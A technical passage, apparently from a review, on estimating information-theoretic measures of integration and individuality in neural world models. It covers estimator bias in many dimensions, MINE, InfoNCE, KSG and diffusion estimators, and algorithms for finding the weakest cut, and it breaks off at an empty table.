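Measuring only z keeps the scores below 160 bits, but it ignores whatever the model stores in m. For example, when an object moves behind a wall, m can preserve its position even if z no longer represents it. A candidate made only of categorical variables would then seem to disappear, and a new one to begin when the object reappeared.

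### Vector quantisation of V-JEPA 2

Vector quantisation can turn a continuous model's activations into discrete codes after training. It replaces each activation vector with the index of the nearest entry in a codebook of K vectors, so each code carries at most log₂ K bits. Rotating the activations and the codebook together doesn't change which entry is nearest, so the codes don't depend on the choice of axes, unlike codes made by binning each coordinate.

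*Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) applied this to the video model V-JEPA 2, with eight codes and 48 videos. At the image size Liu used, the model has 196 patches for each pair of frames, so the codes turn each pair into a 14 × 14 grid of cells, each with eight possible states. No local rule connects one grid to the next, so the sequence of grids is not a cellular automaton, although it looks like one.

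Training ended with only five of the eight codes in use. With two other settings, the codebook collapsed, meaning most activations received the same code. Averaging the patches in each frame before assigning codes also left very few codes in use, because it removed differences such as those between a hand and the background.

To find out whether the codes distinguish activities, Liu took the most common code in each video. The same code was usually the most common for all five activities. It was the most common in nearly all the archery videos and in about 70% of the marching videos. These shares mean that a video's code provides 0.17 bits of information about which of the two activities it shows. (Liu reports 0.117 bits, which is the value in nats.)

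This is weak evidence that the codes distinguish activities. Each activity had at most ten videos, so the difference between marching and archery comes from about three videos, and the difference in each of the other two comparisons comes from about one. The published p-value for those two comparisons, 0.0001, matches a test with 160 counts per activity instead of ten.

The codes discard the length of each activation and its exact direction, reducing 1,024 numbers to at most 3 bits, so two different objects can easily share a code. V-JEPA 2 still computes with the full activations, so the codes have the same dynamical gap as sparse autoencoder features.

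### States that predict themselves

Vector quantisation preserves whichever differences between activations are largest. Guttenberg, Biehl and Kanai (2016), in *Neural Coarse-Graining*, instead train a network to find discrete states that can predict their own future. One part of the network assigns each short stretch of data to one of K classes, and a second part predicts a later class from the earlier ones. Training maximises

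(entropy of the classes over the whole recording) − (average error in predicting the later class).

Without the first term, the network could put everything in one class and predict it perfectly. If the classes are definite and the predictor is the best possible one that uses only the current class, the difference equals the information that the current class carries about the later one. This is A* for the class variable over the chosen time gap. It also equals NTIC if we count the whole original state as the environment, because the class is a function of that state. With K classes, the score is at most log₂ K bits.

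Suppose x is a Gaussian variable with a correlation of 0.9 between steps. Its A* is then 1.20 bits. The natural way to divide x into two classes is by sign. The sign stays the same 85.6% of the time, which gives an A* of 0.41 bits, so the two classes keep about a third of the information.

The method is designed to discard anything it can't predict. Guttenberg and colleagues tested it on a signal that changed slowly from independent noise to noise with memory and back. The type of noise was predictable, even though the individual values couldn't be predicted far ahead. With two classes, the network identified the type of noise without labels. In the harder cases they tabulate, its output correlated with the true mixture at 0.75 to 0.84.

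Training was unreliable in other tests. When the signal alternated between Gaussian and two-valued noise, the correlation was 0.86 with one batch size and 0.008 with a larger one. For one type of three-valued noise, the network never detected the difference. Failing to find persistent states is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

The method can also discard useful information. Guttenberg and colleagues applied it to data from movement sensors worn by people who were walking, sitting or doing other activities. A classifier that used only the 20 learned classes identified the activity with 87.4% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the original features. The learned classes largely followed the fixed order in which the volunteers had performed the activities, so the predictable pattern the network found came partly from the design of the experiment.

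In a world model, the most predictable classes could likewise describe a slow change in the scenery or the agent's routine. Training is also designed to raise A*, so a high value isn't independent evidence of an individual. A better test would compute the classes from only one candidate's variables and then calculate nC using the model's full state. Because the classes are discrete, nC would be finite, and a high value would show that the candidate's next class depends heavily on information outside its current class.

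## Estimating information from finite samples in many dimensions

Once we have chosen the parts and made the information between them finite, we still have to estimate that information from N recorded states. With hundreds of dimensions, the estimate can be mostly bias (average error). The bias also differs between cuts and between candidates, so it can change which cut or candidate looks best.

### False dependence in Gaussian estimates

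The simplest method is to calculate the covariance matrix of the samples and put it into the Gaussian formulas. Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate. If two variables are independent, their correlation in N samples is still rarely exactly zero. Its square averages about 1/N, and a small correlation r gives r²/2 nats of mutual information, so each pair of variables adds about 1/(2N) nats of false dependence. Two independent groups with d₁ and d₂ dimensions form d₁d₂ pairs, which gives a bias of about

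d₁d₂/(2N) nats.

With 100,000 samples of a 1,000-dimensional latent state, the estimate of the information shared across a cut into two halves of 500 variables is biased upward by 1.25 nats. For a cut that separates one variable from the other 999, the bias is 0.005 nats. A search for the weakest cut will therefore favour lopsided cuts. If the two halves are independent and each variable shares 0.1 nats with the rest of its own half, the correct cut scores 1.25 nats and cutting off a single variable scores about 0.105, so the search misses the correct cut.

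The simple formula is accurate only when N is much larger than the number of dimensions. Rice (2026), in *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, derives the exact bias for independent Gaussian samples:

½ Σ [ψ((N − i + 1)/2) − ψ((N − d₁ − i + 1)/2)],

where i runs from 1 to d₂ and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. With only 2,000 samples, the even cut has a bias of 85 nats, compared with 62.5 from the simple formula. With fewer samples than dimensions, the joint covariance matrix has a determinant of zero and the estimate is infinite.

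The exact bias doesn't depend on the true covariances, so we can subtract it without knowing them. The remaining random error is much smaller. For the even cut with 100,000 samples, its standard deviation is about 0.004 nats when the halves are independent. After the correction, the search in the example would find the right cut.

Rice tested the correction on simulated markets with 250 observations, in which five signals carried 0.436 nats of information about five asset returns. Adding 80 irrelevant signals raised the average uncorrected estimate from 0.485 to 1.494 nats, while the corrected estimate stayed between 0.433 and 0.440. A common alternative, shrinking the covariance matrix towards a simpler one, removed the real information along with the false and lowered the estimate to 0.004 nats.

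The correction also worked on real stock returns, which are not Gaussian. Rice shifted the returns of four industries in time relative to those of eight others, which should remove any dependence between the two groups. The uncorrected estimate averaged 0.0653 nats, close to the 0.0660 that the formula predicts. The match is encouraging, but twelve series are far fewer than the variables in a latent state.

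Correcting the bias lets us estimate how much dependence there is, but not always locate it. Suppose a single direction in one half of the latent state correlates with a single direction in the other. According to the theory that Rice uses, with 2,000 samples we can learn nothing about this link from the strongest correlation we find between the halves unless the true correlation exceeds 0.58. There could therefore be a link of up to 0.2 nats whose directions we cannot find.

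The true mutual information is usually lower for lopsided cuts than for even ones, so removing the estimation bias does not remove the preference for lopsided cuts. *A Bayesian alternative to mutual information for the hierarchical clustering* (2015) points out that mutual information grows with the size of the groups. For example, if 1,000 variables all correlate with one another at 0.1, the true value is 1.68 nats for the even cut and 0.05 nats for the cut between one variable and the rest.

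Estimates for discrete variables have a similar bias. For two variables with r and s possible values, *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the bias from N samples as about (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2N) nats. Two groups of five on/off features have 32 combinations each, so with 100,000 samples the bias is about 0.005 nats. Two groups of ten have 1,024 combinations each, and about a million joint combinations, which is more than the 100,000 samples. If the features are independent and on half the time, the bias is then about 2.4 nats. The formula gives 5.2 nats, which is too high because it assumes many samples for each joint combination.

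For two groups of ten continuous variables, the Gaussian estimate has a bias of only 0.0005 nats. This is much smaller than the bias from estimating a million probabilities, because the Gaussian method estimates only 100 covariances between the groups. However, it misses any dependence that doesn't affect the covariances.

### Bias in measures of integration and individuality

We can find the bias of the other measures by counting pairs in the same way. Suppose all 1,000 variables are white noise, meaning they are independent of one another and of their own past. The information between successive states, I(Xₜ;Xₜ₊₁), involves d² pairs, because each present variable pairs with each future one. Whole-minus-sum subtracts the d₁² and d₂² pairs within the parts, which leaves 2d₁d₂ pairs and a bias of d₁d₂/N. For an even cut, that is d²/(4N), or 2.5 nats with 100,000 samples.

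The table gives the bias in nats for three cuts. For A* and nC, the candidate S is the smaller group.

| Measure | Bias | 500/500 | 100/900 | 1/999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total correlation of the two groups | d₁d₂/(2N) | 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.005 |
| Whole-minus-sum | d₁d₂/N | 2.50 | 0.90 | 0.010 |
| Stochastic interaction | 3d₁d₂/(2N) | 3.75 | 1.35 | 0.015 |
| A* | d₁²/(2N) | 1.25 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
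| nC | d₁d₂/(2N) | 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.005 |

In pure noise, large candidates therefore appear to carry information from their own past and to receive information from their environment. For small candidates, the estimate of A* has almost no bias, but a large environment can still inflate nC.

The bias in nC can be serious when data are scarce. nC conditions on the candidate's present state, and Rice shows that, for Gaussian variables, conditioning on k variables has the same effect on the bias as losing k samples. With 2,000 samples and a ten-dimensional candidate, the bias is 3.5 nats, while the simple formula gives only 2.5. Each irrelevant neuron added to the environment increases the bias further.

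### Correlated time steps

These formulas assume that the samples are independent, but successive states of a network usually resemble each other. Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, explain the effect in terms of an effective sample size. If two unrelated series both change slowly, they can drift in the same direction for a long time by chance. The variance of their measured correlation is then about

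(1/N) × [1 + 2 Σ rₓ(u) r_y(u)],

where rₓ(u) is the correlation of x with itself u steps later, r_y(u) is the same for y, and the sum runs over all u from 1 upwards.

If both series have a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive steps, like the variable x we rotated earlier, the factor in brackets is 9.5. A recording of 100,000 steps is then equivalent to about 10,500 independent samples, and the false total correlation across an even cut rises from 1.25 to about 12 nats.

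Whole-minus-sum equals stochastic interaction minus total correlation, so its bias depends on both. Stochastic interaction depends on what is left of each variable after we subtract the prediction from its past. For these simple series, the remainder is white noise, so the bias in stochastic interaction stays at 3.75 nats while the bias in total correlation grows to 12. The estimate of whole-minus-sum is therefore about −8 nats, although the true value is zero. The same estimator can make unrelated variables look integrated if they change quickly and redundant if they change slowly.

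In the same example, the bias of nC stays at 1.25 nats because nC also subtracts what the candidate's past predicts. This protection fails if the recorded state leaves out part of the system's memory, as may happen with sparse autoencoder features, which omit the reconstruction error.

Cliff and colleagues tested Granger causality, a conditional mutual information that uses the past of a series in much the same way. They generated unrelated series and filtered them, which made them change more slowly. Standard tests at the 5% level then found false links in up to 100% of cases. On brain-imaging data, the false-positive rate was over 80% for mutual information and 65% for Granger causality. Prewhitening, which removes the predictable part of a series before the test, almost never solved the problem. Tests based on the effective sample size kept the false-positive rate at about 5%.

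Independent samples are easier to get from a world model than from a brain, because a researcher can run the model for many separate episodes and take one pair of successive states from each.

### Nearest-neighbour estimators

To capture dependence of any shape, we need an estimator that doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution. The best-known one is KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. It uses the distances between samples to judge how dense the distribution is at each point:

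1. For each sample (x, y), find the distance to its kth nearest neighbour, where the distance between two samples is the larger of their distances in x and in y.
2. Count the samples that are within this distance in x, whatever their y, and call the number nₓ. Count n_y in the same way.
3. Calculate ψ(k) + ψ(N) − the average of [ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)].

The result is roughly the average of log(kN/(nₓn_y)). If x and y are independent, the share of samples that are close in both is the product of the shares that are close in each, so k is about nₓn_y/N and the logarithm is about zero. If they are dependent, more samples are close in both than this product predicts. The method uses the same distance for x, y and the pair so that the errors in the three entropy estimates partly cancel, as *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* (2019) explains.

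*Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (2016) proves that KSG converges to the true value as N grows. However, *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search to Calculate Mutual Information in High Dimensions* (2023) gives the bias as order N^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions of x and y together. At that rate, halving the bias takes about a thousand times as many samples when D = 10 and about a million times as many when D = 20.

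The underlying problem is that even a point's nearest neighbours are far away in many dimensions. If we spread 100,000 points evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube that contains one point on average must have sides of 0.32 in ten dimensions, 0.56 in twenty and 0.99 in 1,000. KSG treats the density as constant within each neighbourhood, which makes little sense when the neighbourhood spans nearly the full range of every dimension.

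Strong dependence causes errors even in two dimensions. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) proves that the required number of samples grows exponentially with the true mutual information. If two single variables have a true mutual information of 10 nats, KSG with k = 1 needs at least about 8,100 samples to get within 1 nat of it. Variables in a network can easily be this dependent, because many are almost exact functions of others.

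When estimates of mutual information from finite samples in many dimensions are wrong, they are usually too low. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) puts the practical limit of traditional methods at about ten dimensions in total.

### Estimators that train a critic

Variational estimators train a neural network, the critic, to tell real pairs (x, y) from shuffled pairs, in which x and y come from different samples. The easier it is to tell them apart, the more information x and y share. The critic assigns a number T(x, y) to each pair, and the MINE estimator chooses the critic that maximises

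(average of T over real pairs) − log(average of eᵀ over shuffled pairs).

With exact averages, this quantity never exceeds the true mutual information, whichever critic is used. The best critic reaches the true value, and its output T equals, up to an additive constant, the logarithm of how many times more likely the pair is in the real data than in the shuffled data.

The second average is hard to estimate from samples because it depends mostly on the rare shuffled pairs that look real. If x and y share 10 nats, such a pair turns up only about once in e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 shuffled pairs. A smaller sample will probably contain none, which makes the second term too small and the estimate too high. MINE's estimates therefore vary a lot from run to run and can exceed the true value. SMILE limits T to between −τ and τ, which reduces the variation but adds a bias.

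InfoNCE avoids the rare pairs by making the critic play a guessing game. Given xᵢ and a batch of K candidates for its partner, the critic has to pick the right one. The estimate is

log K + the average over i of log [ exp T(xᵢ,yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp T(xᵢ,yⱼ) ].

The fraction is the probability that the critic assigns to the correct partner. It can't exceed 1, so the second term can't exceed zero, and the estimate can't exceed log K. With a batch of 128, the ceiling is 7 bits, or 4.85 nats. Measuring 20 nats would require a batch of at least 485 million.

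A theorem by McAllester and Stratos shows that this kind of limit is hard to avoid. Any lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for every distribution can grow no faster than log N, where N is the number of samples, according to the summary in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026). Doubling the largest value we can guarantee therefore requires roughly squaring the number of samples, for example from 100,000 to 10 billion.

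Foresti and colleagues illustrate that the log N ceiling seen with narrow bins also applies to any estimator that uses no prior knowledge of the distribution. If y records which of n equal intervals contains a random number x, the mutual information is log n, but the estimate cannot exceed log N.

The information in a latent state can easily exceed such limits. If 1,000 independent variables each have a correlation of 0.9 between steps, the state carries 830 nats of information about its next value. The Gaussian formula can recover a value this large from 100,000 samples only because it assumes that the distribution is Gaussian.

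### Flows, diffusion models and slices

Generative estimators learn the distribution itself. A normalising flow is a network that computes an invertible function, so passing x through one flow and y through another doesn't change their mutual information. We can train the flows to make x and y each Gaussian and then apply the determinant formula. This works for variables whose individual distributions are complicated, but two Gaussian variables need not be jointly Gaussian. If y equals x multiplied by a random sign, for example, their correlation is zero, so the formula gives zero information even though the variables are dependent. More flexible versions fit a richer joint distribution after the flows. Abdelaleem and colleagues object that a flow preserves the number of dimensions, so it doesn't reduce the number of samples required.

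Diffusion-based estimators gradually add noise to x and train a network to estimate the score, the direction in which the density of the noisy x rises fastest. The network learns one score for x alone and another for x when y is known. If y carries no information about x, the two scores are identical. The mutual information is half the average squared difference between them, added up over all noise levels with a weight that depends on how fast the noise grows.

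This method, called MINDE, has no ceiling at log N, but its result isn't a lower bound, and errors in the scores can make it too high or too low. In practice, it also starts from a small amount of noise instead of none. Foresti and colleagues show how much this can matter with two Gaussian variables whose correlation is 1 − 10⁻⁹. The variables share 10 nats, but adding noise with a variance of only 0.00001 to both reduces this to 5.4. Rounding can cause errors of similar size. The mutual information is 6.56 nats at a correlation of 0.999999 and infinite at a correlation of 1, yet the difference between these correlations is close to the precision of 32-bit numbers.

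Sliced mutual information avoids high-dimensional estimation by projecting x and y onto random directions, measuring the mutual information between the two resulting numbers, and averaging over many directions. Each measurement is easy because it involves only two variables, but the average differs from the mutual information between x and y. Suppose x and y each have 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates, and each coordinate of y correlates at 0.9 with the matching coordinate of x. The true mutual information is 830 nats, while the sliced version is 0.0004 nats, because two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal.

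If we then discard all but the first coordinate of x and of y, sliced mutual information rises to 0.83 nats, whereas ordinary mutual information can't increase when we discard data. Sliced values also don't obey the chain rule, so the sums and differences that define A*, nC and whole-minus-sum are no longer meaningful.

### Few samples, if the dependence has few dimensions

Abdelaleem and colleagues asked whether variational estimators can work when there are fewer samples than dimensions. In their main test, x and y depended on each other through ten pairs of hidden variables that shared 4 bits of information in total. They passed each side's ten variables through a random network that mapped them to 500 dimensions.

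A critic trained on so few samples eventually starts to memorise individual pairs. Its score on the training data then rises past the true value, with nothing in that score to show when this happens. Its score on new data rises at first and then collapses. Abdelaleem and colleagues stop training when the score on new data peaks and report the training score at that point. With this rule, all the estimators they compared came close to 4 bits with a few hundred samples.

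They also check whether the result depends on the sample size:

1. Divide the data into γ equal parts, for γ from 1 to 10, and estimate the information separately in each part.
2. Give the critic more internal dimensions until the estimates stop rising.
3. Plot the average estimate against γ. If the points lie close to a straight line, extend it to γ = 0, which corresponds to infinite data.
4. If the points don't lie close to a line, report that the estimate has failed.

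The Gaussian bias shows why this can work. It is proportional to 1/N, so dividing the data into γ parts multiplies it by γ, and extending the line to γ = 0 gives the true value. With 256 samples, the full procedure gave a result very close to 4 bits. The scatter between the parts also provides an error estimate, which most estimators lack.

The method did well on more realistic data. In one test, x and y were noisy 784-pixel images of the same handwritten digit, so they shared about 3.3 bits. The estimate from 16,384 pairs was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. With colour photographs, the estimates from a critic trained from scratch were still rising at about 100,000 pairs.

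Higher values of mutual information were harder to estimate. At 8 bits, InfoNCE levelled off near its ceiling of 7 bits, and SMILE greatly overestimated the information when it had many samples. SMILE remained accurate when Abdelaleem and colleagues added noise to the critic's internal representation and penalised the critic for storing unnecessary detail.

The dependence must have few dimensions for the estimates to be accurate. When the same 4 bits were spread over 100 hidden pairs, the critic recovered only part of the information, even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 pairs, the estimates stayed far below the true value. The analysis suggests that the number of samples must be at least on the order of K²/I, where K is the number of hidden dimensions and I is the information. The Gaussian bias also grows with the square of the number of dimensions.

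This makes A* and nC realistic to estimate for small candidates, because a five-dimensional candidate's dependence on a much larger environment usually has about five dimensions too. Whole-minus-sum is harder to estimate because it includes the information that the entire latent state carries about its next value. If the state carries 500 independent variables forward, that dependence has no compact description.

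### A benchmark with no universal winner

Foresti and colleagues compared seven nearest-neighbour, variational and diffusion-based estimators of mutual information. They used artificial distributions with one to three dimensions and true mutual information between 0 and 10 nats, then varied the sample size and the number of dimensions separately. They also paired real images with the same label or related brightness, so that the mutual information between the paired images was known.

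No family of estimators was best in every setting. In few dimensions, the nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than the variational ones, especially when the true value was high, and they took much less computing time. The variational estimators worked well with small samples when the true value was low, but their estimates were too low when it was high. The diffusion-based estimators scaled best to many dimensions and high values, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate when samples were scarce.

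The estimates also depended on the shape of each variable's distribution. With 64 dimensions on each side, 100,000 samples and a true value of 128 nats, the better of the two diffusion-based estimators gave about 100 nats for Gaussian data. When Foresti and colleagues transformed each variable to be uniformly distributed, which doesn't change the mutual information, the same estimator gave only about 50 nats. A network's activations may have even more awkward distributions. A ReLU unit, for example, can be exactly zero half the time.

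On the Gaussian data, the plug-in formula would have a bias of only 0.02 nats, so the Gaussian estimate is worth calculating first, before using a neural estimator to look for what it misses.

Estimates were much more accurate when the data was compressed first. For pairs of handwritten digits with 2.3 nats of shared information, MINE's estimate from the raw pixels was off by 0.40 nats. For photographs, Foresti and colleagues first trained a network to extract 16 features, and the errors of MINE and InfoNCE were then at most 0.02 and 0.03 nats. KSG was nearly perfect on the same features, even though x and y together had 32 dimensions. However, the paired photographs shared only a label with ten possible values, and a network trained to recognise labels would make that label easy to read. Finding a compression for an unknown entity in a world model is much harder.

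Compression can also make integration appear to rise. It can only reduce mutual information, but a whole-minus-sum measure subtracts the parts' total from the whole's information, so the measure increases if compression removes more from the parts than from the whole.

### Why subtracting bounds gives no bound

The same problem affects all estimators that give lower bounds. Suppose the two halves of a system are independent and each carries 10 nats about its own future. The whole then carries 20 nats, and whole-minus-sum is 20 − 10 − 10 = 0. InfoNCE with a batch size of 128 can give at most 4.85 nats for each term, so the result is 4.85 − 4.85 − 4.85 = −4.85 nats.

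The estimate of whole-minus-sum can also be too high. If the whole carries 4 nats and each half carries 2, the true value is again zero. But if one critic recovers 3.8 nats for the whole and two weaker critics recover 1.5 nats each for the halves, the estimate is 0.8 nats. The system then looks integrated when it isn't, even though all three estimates are valid lower bounds. To guarantee a minimum value for whole-minus-sum, we would need a lower bound for the whole and upper bounds for the parts.

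Random errors add up too. If each of the three terms has an independent error of 0.12 bits, as in the test with handwritten digits, the difference has an error of about 0.2 bits. When the terms are large, even a small relative error is serious, since 1% of 830 nats is 8.3 nats.

Conditional mutual information has the same problem, because we usually calculate it as a difference. For example, nC is I(Sₜ,Eₜ;Sₜ₊₁) minus A*.

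For a world model that runs on its own predictions, we can do better by writing nC as a difference of entropies:

nC = H(Sₜ₊₁|Sₜ) − H(Sₜ₊₁|Sₜ,Eₜ).

If the candidate consists of some of Dreamer's categorical variables, the network calculates their probabilities from the full state and the action. If we count the action as part of the environment, we can compute the second entropy directly from these probabilities. To bound the first entropy from above, we can train any predictor whose only input is the candidate's present state. Its expected log loss on new data can't be lower than H(Sₜ₊₁|Sₜ), so the loss minus the second entropy is an upper bound on nC, apart from sampling error. For example, if the loss is 1.30 nats and the second entropy is 1.25 nats, nC is at most 0.05 nats.

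The same predictor gives a lower bound on A*, which equals H(Sₜ₊₁) − H(Sₜ₊₁|Sₜ). A poor predictor underestimates A* and overestimates nC, and both errors make the candidate look less like an individual than it is. A high A* and a low nC are therefore good evidence of individuality, while a low A* or a high nC may only mean that the predictor was poor.

This approach can show that two parts of a network are weakly integrated, but not that they are strongly integrated. Stochastic interaction, a measure of integration, is the sum of the parts' conditional entropies minus the conditional entropy of the whole. Predictors for the two parts give upper bounds on their conditional entropies. When the model's own probabilities give the conditional entropy of the whole, subtracting it from the sum of those bounds gives an upper bound on stochastic interaction, but not a lower bound.

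### Correcting information decompositions

Splitting information into redundant, unique and synergistic pieces adds another source of bias. For Gaussian variables, we know the bias of each ordinary mutual information, but not how to divide it among the pieces. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) proposes correcting the union information, which is the least information that two sources could jointly carry about a target, given how each source relates to the target on its own. The correction reduces the union information by the same percentage as the joint mutual information. If the joint estimate is 3 nats and 1 nat of that is bias, it reduces the union information by a third. The pieces are then calculated from the corrected values.

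Venkatesh and colleagues tested the rule with ten dimensions for each source and for the target, using 100 random samples of each size. The corrected pieces were closer to the true values than the uncorrected ones, even when samples were few. They call the rule heuristic because they haven't proved how large the remaining bias is. Before applying it to recordings from the mouse brain, they reduced the data from each region to its ten main components to get reasonable estimates.

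Anyone using the rule should check the formula for the entropy bias, because the version that Venkatesh and colleagues print lacks a factor of ½ that appears in the corrected estimator in *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix* (2013). As printed, the formula would subtract twice the right amount.

### Higher-order information in larger systems

The number of pieces in a full decomposition grows so fast with the number of parts that computing them all quickly becomes impossible. *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems* (Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by computing a single quantity for the whole system. It keeps the relation between each present variable and each future variable fixed, and finds the smallest total information between present and future that is compatible with all these pairwise relations. The rest of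 the actual information between present and future is higher-order, and the paper calls it M-information.

For Gaussian variables, finding the minimum is a convex problem, so any local minimum the search finds is also the global minimum. The search considers only Gaussian distributions, so in general it gives an upper bound on the pairwise part and a lower bound on M-information.

Liardi and colleagues tested the method on pairs of coupled units like those in the earlier comparison of integration measures. M-information was highest when the units influenced each other strongly and their noise was uncorrelated, as Mediano and colleagues wanted from a measure of integration. Unlike stochastic interaction, it didn't count shared noise as integration.

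They estimated the pairwise part from random samples of known systems, using the correction of Venkatesh and colleagues. About 1,000 samples gave acceptable errors even for their larger systems, and 10,000 gave errors below 1% at every size they tested. The relative error in M-information can be much larger. If the pairwise part makes up 95% of the total, a 1% error in it changes M-information, the remaining 5%, by about a fifth.

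They also used the method on a nonlinear model of neural populations, after fitting a Gaussian copula, which replaces each variable with a Gaussian one that ranks the samples in the same order. The result doesn't depend on how we scale each variable, even nonlinearly. It still misses any dependence that the correlations between the transformed variables don't capture.

Lyu and colleagues offer a faster way to compute a related quantity, the total synergy of many sources about one target. The computation grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, so 1,000 dimensions are practical. Splitting the synergy into the parts that need exactly two sources, exactly three and so on takes far more computation, because it involves every group of each size. The software library *THOI* (2025) computes several higher-order measures in batches for large collections of small groups, and corrects each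 Gaussian entropy for bias.

When the covariance matrix is nearly singular, as it often is when some activations almost duplicate others, Lyu and colleagues add a small constant λ to every variance to keep the result finite. This changes the covariances in the same way as adding independent noise with variance λ to every variable, so λ also sets the resolution of the estimate.

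## Searching for the weakest cut and the best candidate

So far we have scored one cut or one candidate at a time. But integration is the value at the weakest of all possible cuts, and finding an individual means comparing all possible candidates. A system with 1,000 parts has too many cuts and candidates to try them all.

### Why the weakest cut, and how many cuts there are

Suppose a system has two halves that never interact, while the parts inside each half interact strongly. A cut that runs through both halves loses a lot of information, which makes the system look integrated. Only the cut between the halves, where no information is lost, shows that they are separate systems. Measures of integration therefore use the smallest information loss over all cuts. Tegmark calls the cut with this smallest loss the "cruelest cut".

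A system of d parts can be cut in two in 2ᵈ⁻¹ − 1 ways. Each part can go on either side, which gives 2ᵈ arrangements. Swapping the sides gives the same cut, so we halve this number, then subtract one for the arrangement that leaves a side empty. There are 524,287 cuts for 20 parts and about 5 × 10³⁰⁰ for 1,000.

For some measures, we can ignore cuts into three or more pieces. *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi, 2017) points out that the loss under these measures grows as we divide a system further, so the minimum is always at a two-way cut. This is true of total correlation and stochastic interaction but not of whole-minus-sum. If three parts hold copies of one unchanging bit, whole-minus-sum is −1 bit for every two-way cut and −2 bits for the three-way cut.

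### Cuts of unequal size

Even without sampling bias, the weakest cut often separates a single part from the rest, because two groups can't share more information than the entropy of the smaller one. The usual remedy, which Mediano and colleagues trace to Balduzzi and Tononi, is to divide each cut's value by

K = (r − 1) × (entropy of the piece with the least entropy),

where r is the number of pieces. We choose the cut with the lowest ratio and then report its original, undivided value.

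In the earlier example of 1,000 Gaussian variables that all correlate at 0.1, an even cut scores 1.68 nats and cutting off one variable scores 0.05. If each variable has variance 1, the smaller groups have entropies of 685 and 1.42 nats, so the ratios of score to entropy are 0.0025 and 0.037. Normalisation therefore selects the even cut, and we report 1.68 nats instead of 0.05.

For continuous variables, this choice depends on the units. If we measure them in units ten times as large, each standard deviation falls to 0.1 and the entropy of 500 variables becomes −466 nats. Dividing by a negative K reverses the ranking, so if two cuts have the same K, the one that loses more information gets the lower ratio. Kitazono and colleagues reject this normalisation for continuous data because differential entropy can be negative, and they consider it an open question whether and how to normalise. Comparing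 only even cuts avoids the problem, but then no cut can separate an entity of 50 parts from the other 950.

### Queyranne's algorithm

For some measures, an algorithm by Queyranne finds the weakest cut without trying them all. Let f(S) be the value of the cut between a group S and everything else. The algorithm requires f to be submodular, which means that adding a part u to a group raises f at least as much as adding u to any larger group that contains the first one:

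f(S + u) − f(S) ≥ f(T + u) − f(T) whenever T contains S but not u.

Hidaka and Oizumi (2017), in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*, showed that mutual information has this property. It follows from the same property of entropy, since a new part adds less uncertainty when we already know more of the other parts. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start a group with any part and add the others one at a time, always choosing the part u with the lowest f(group + u) − f(u).
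2. Record the value of cutting off the last part added. Submodularity guarantees that no other cut between this part and the one added just before it is weaker.
3. Merge those two parts into one and repeat until everything has merged. The lowest recorded value belongs to the weakest cut.

This works because the weakest cut either separates the last two parts, so we have already recorded its value, or keeps them together, so merging them doesn't rule it out. The search evaluates f about d³/3 times, or 41,699 times for 50 parts and about 330 million for 1,000. Kitazono and colleagues estimate from their timings that 100 parts would take a little over three minutes for stochastic interaction, compared with about 10²⁵ seconds for trying every cut.

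The guarantee covers the mutual information between two groups, either at one moment or over two successive states taken together, but not stochastic interaction. Stochastic interaction contains conditional entropies such as H(Uₜ₊₁|Uₜ), which equals H(Uₜ,Uₜ₊₁) − H(Uₜ), and a difference between two submodular functions need not be submodular. Geometric integrated information isn't submodular either, and even mutual information stops being submodular when it is divided by K.

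Kitazono and colleagues tested whether the algorithm works anyway. In random Gaussian networks with 14 parts, where they could check every cut, it always found the weakest cut for stochastic interaction. For geometric integrated information, it succeeded in all the fully random networks and in 97% of those made of two unconnected blocks. In the failures, the algorithm cut off a single part instead of cutting between the blocks, although the resulting value was close to the minimum. Such an error matters much more for finding entities than for computing a score.

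The simulated networks were also an easy test for stochastic interaction. Their connections were so weak that the measure came mostly from correlated noise, and without connections it would equal the total correlation of the noise, which is submodular. Brain recordings from a monkey were a better test. The algorithm found the weakest cut for both measures in all 100 random sets of 14 electrodes. With all 64 electrodes, it agreed with a slower random search on stochastic interaction. Kitazono and colleagues didn't test whole-minus-sum or the corrected measure.

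### Faster methods

Spectral clustering treats the parts as a network, with stronger links between parts that correlate more, and uses the eigenvectors of a matrix describing this network to find groups with weak links between them. Toker and Sommer (2017), in *Information Integration In Large Brain Networks*, use it to propose a few cuts and calculate integrated information only for those. The method found the exact weakest cut in networks of 14 to 16 oscillators. Toker and Sommer also split networks of 50 to 300 oscillators in half so that they knew where the weakest cut was, and the method found good approximations to it.

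Correlations can miss important interactions. The two variables that swap values with a change of sign are uncorrelated at any one moment, even though their whole-minus-sum is 1.66 nats. If a latent state contained many such pairs, a network of same-time correlations would not show which variables belonged together.

The quickest shortcut is to cut the system into all its single parts at once. Decoder-based integrated information, geometric integrated information and causal density originally used this division. It can greatly overstate integration. For example, 500 independent pairs with 0.1 bits shared within each pair have a total correlation of 50 bits, but the weakest two-way cut has a value of 0. With whole-minus-sum, the same division can understate integration. If 1,000 parts hold copies of one unchanging bit, the result is 1 − 1,000 = −999 bits.

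| Method | Evaluations for 1,000 parts | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
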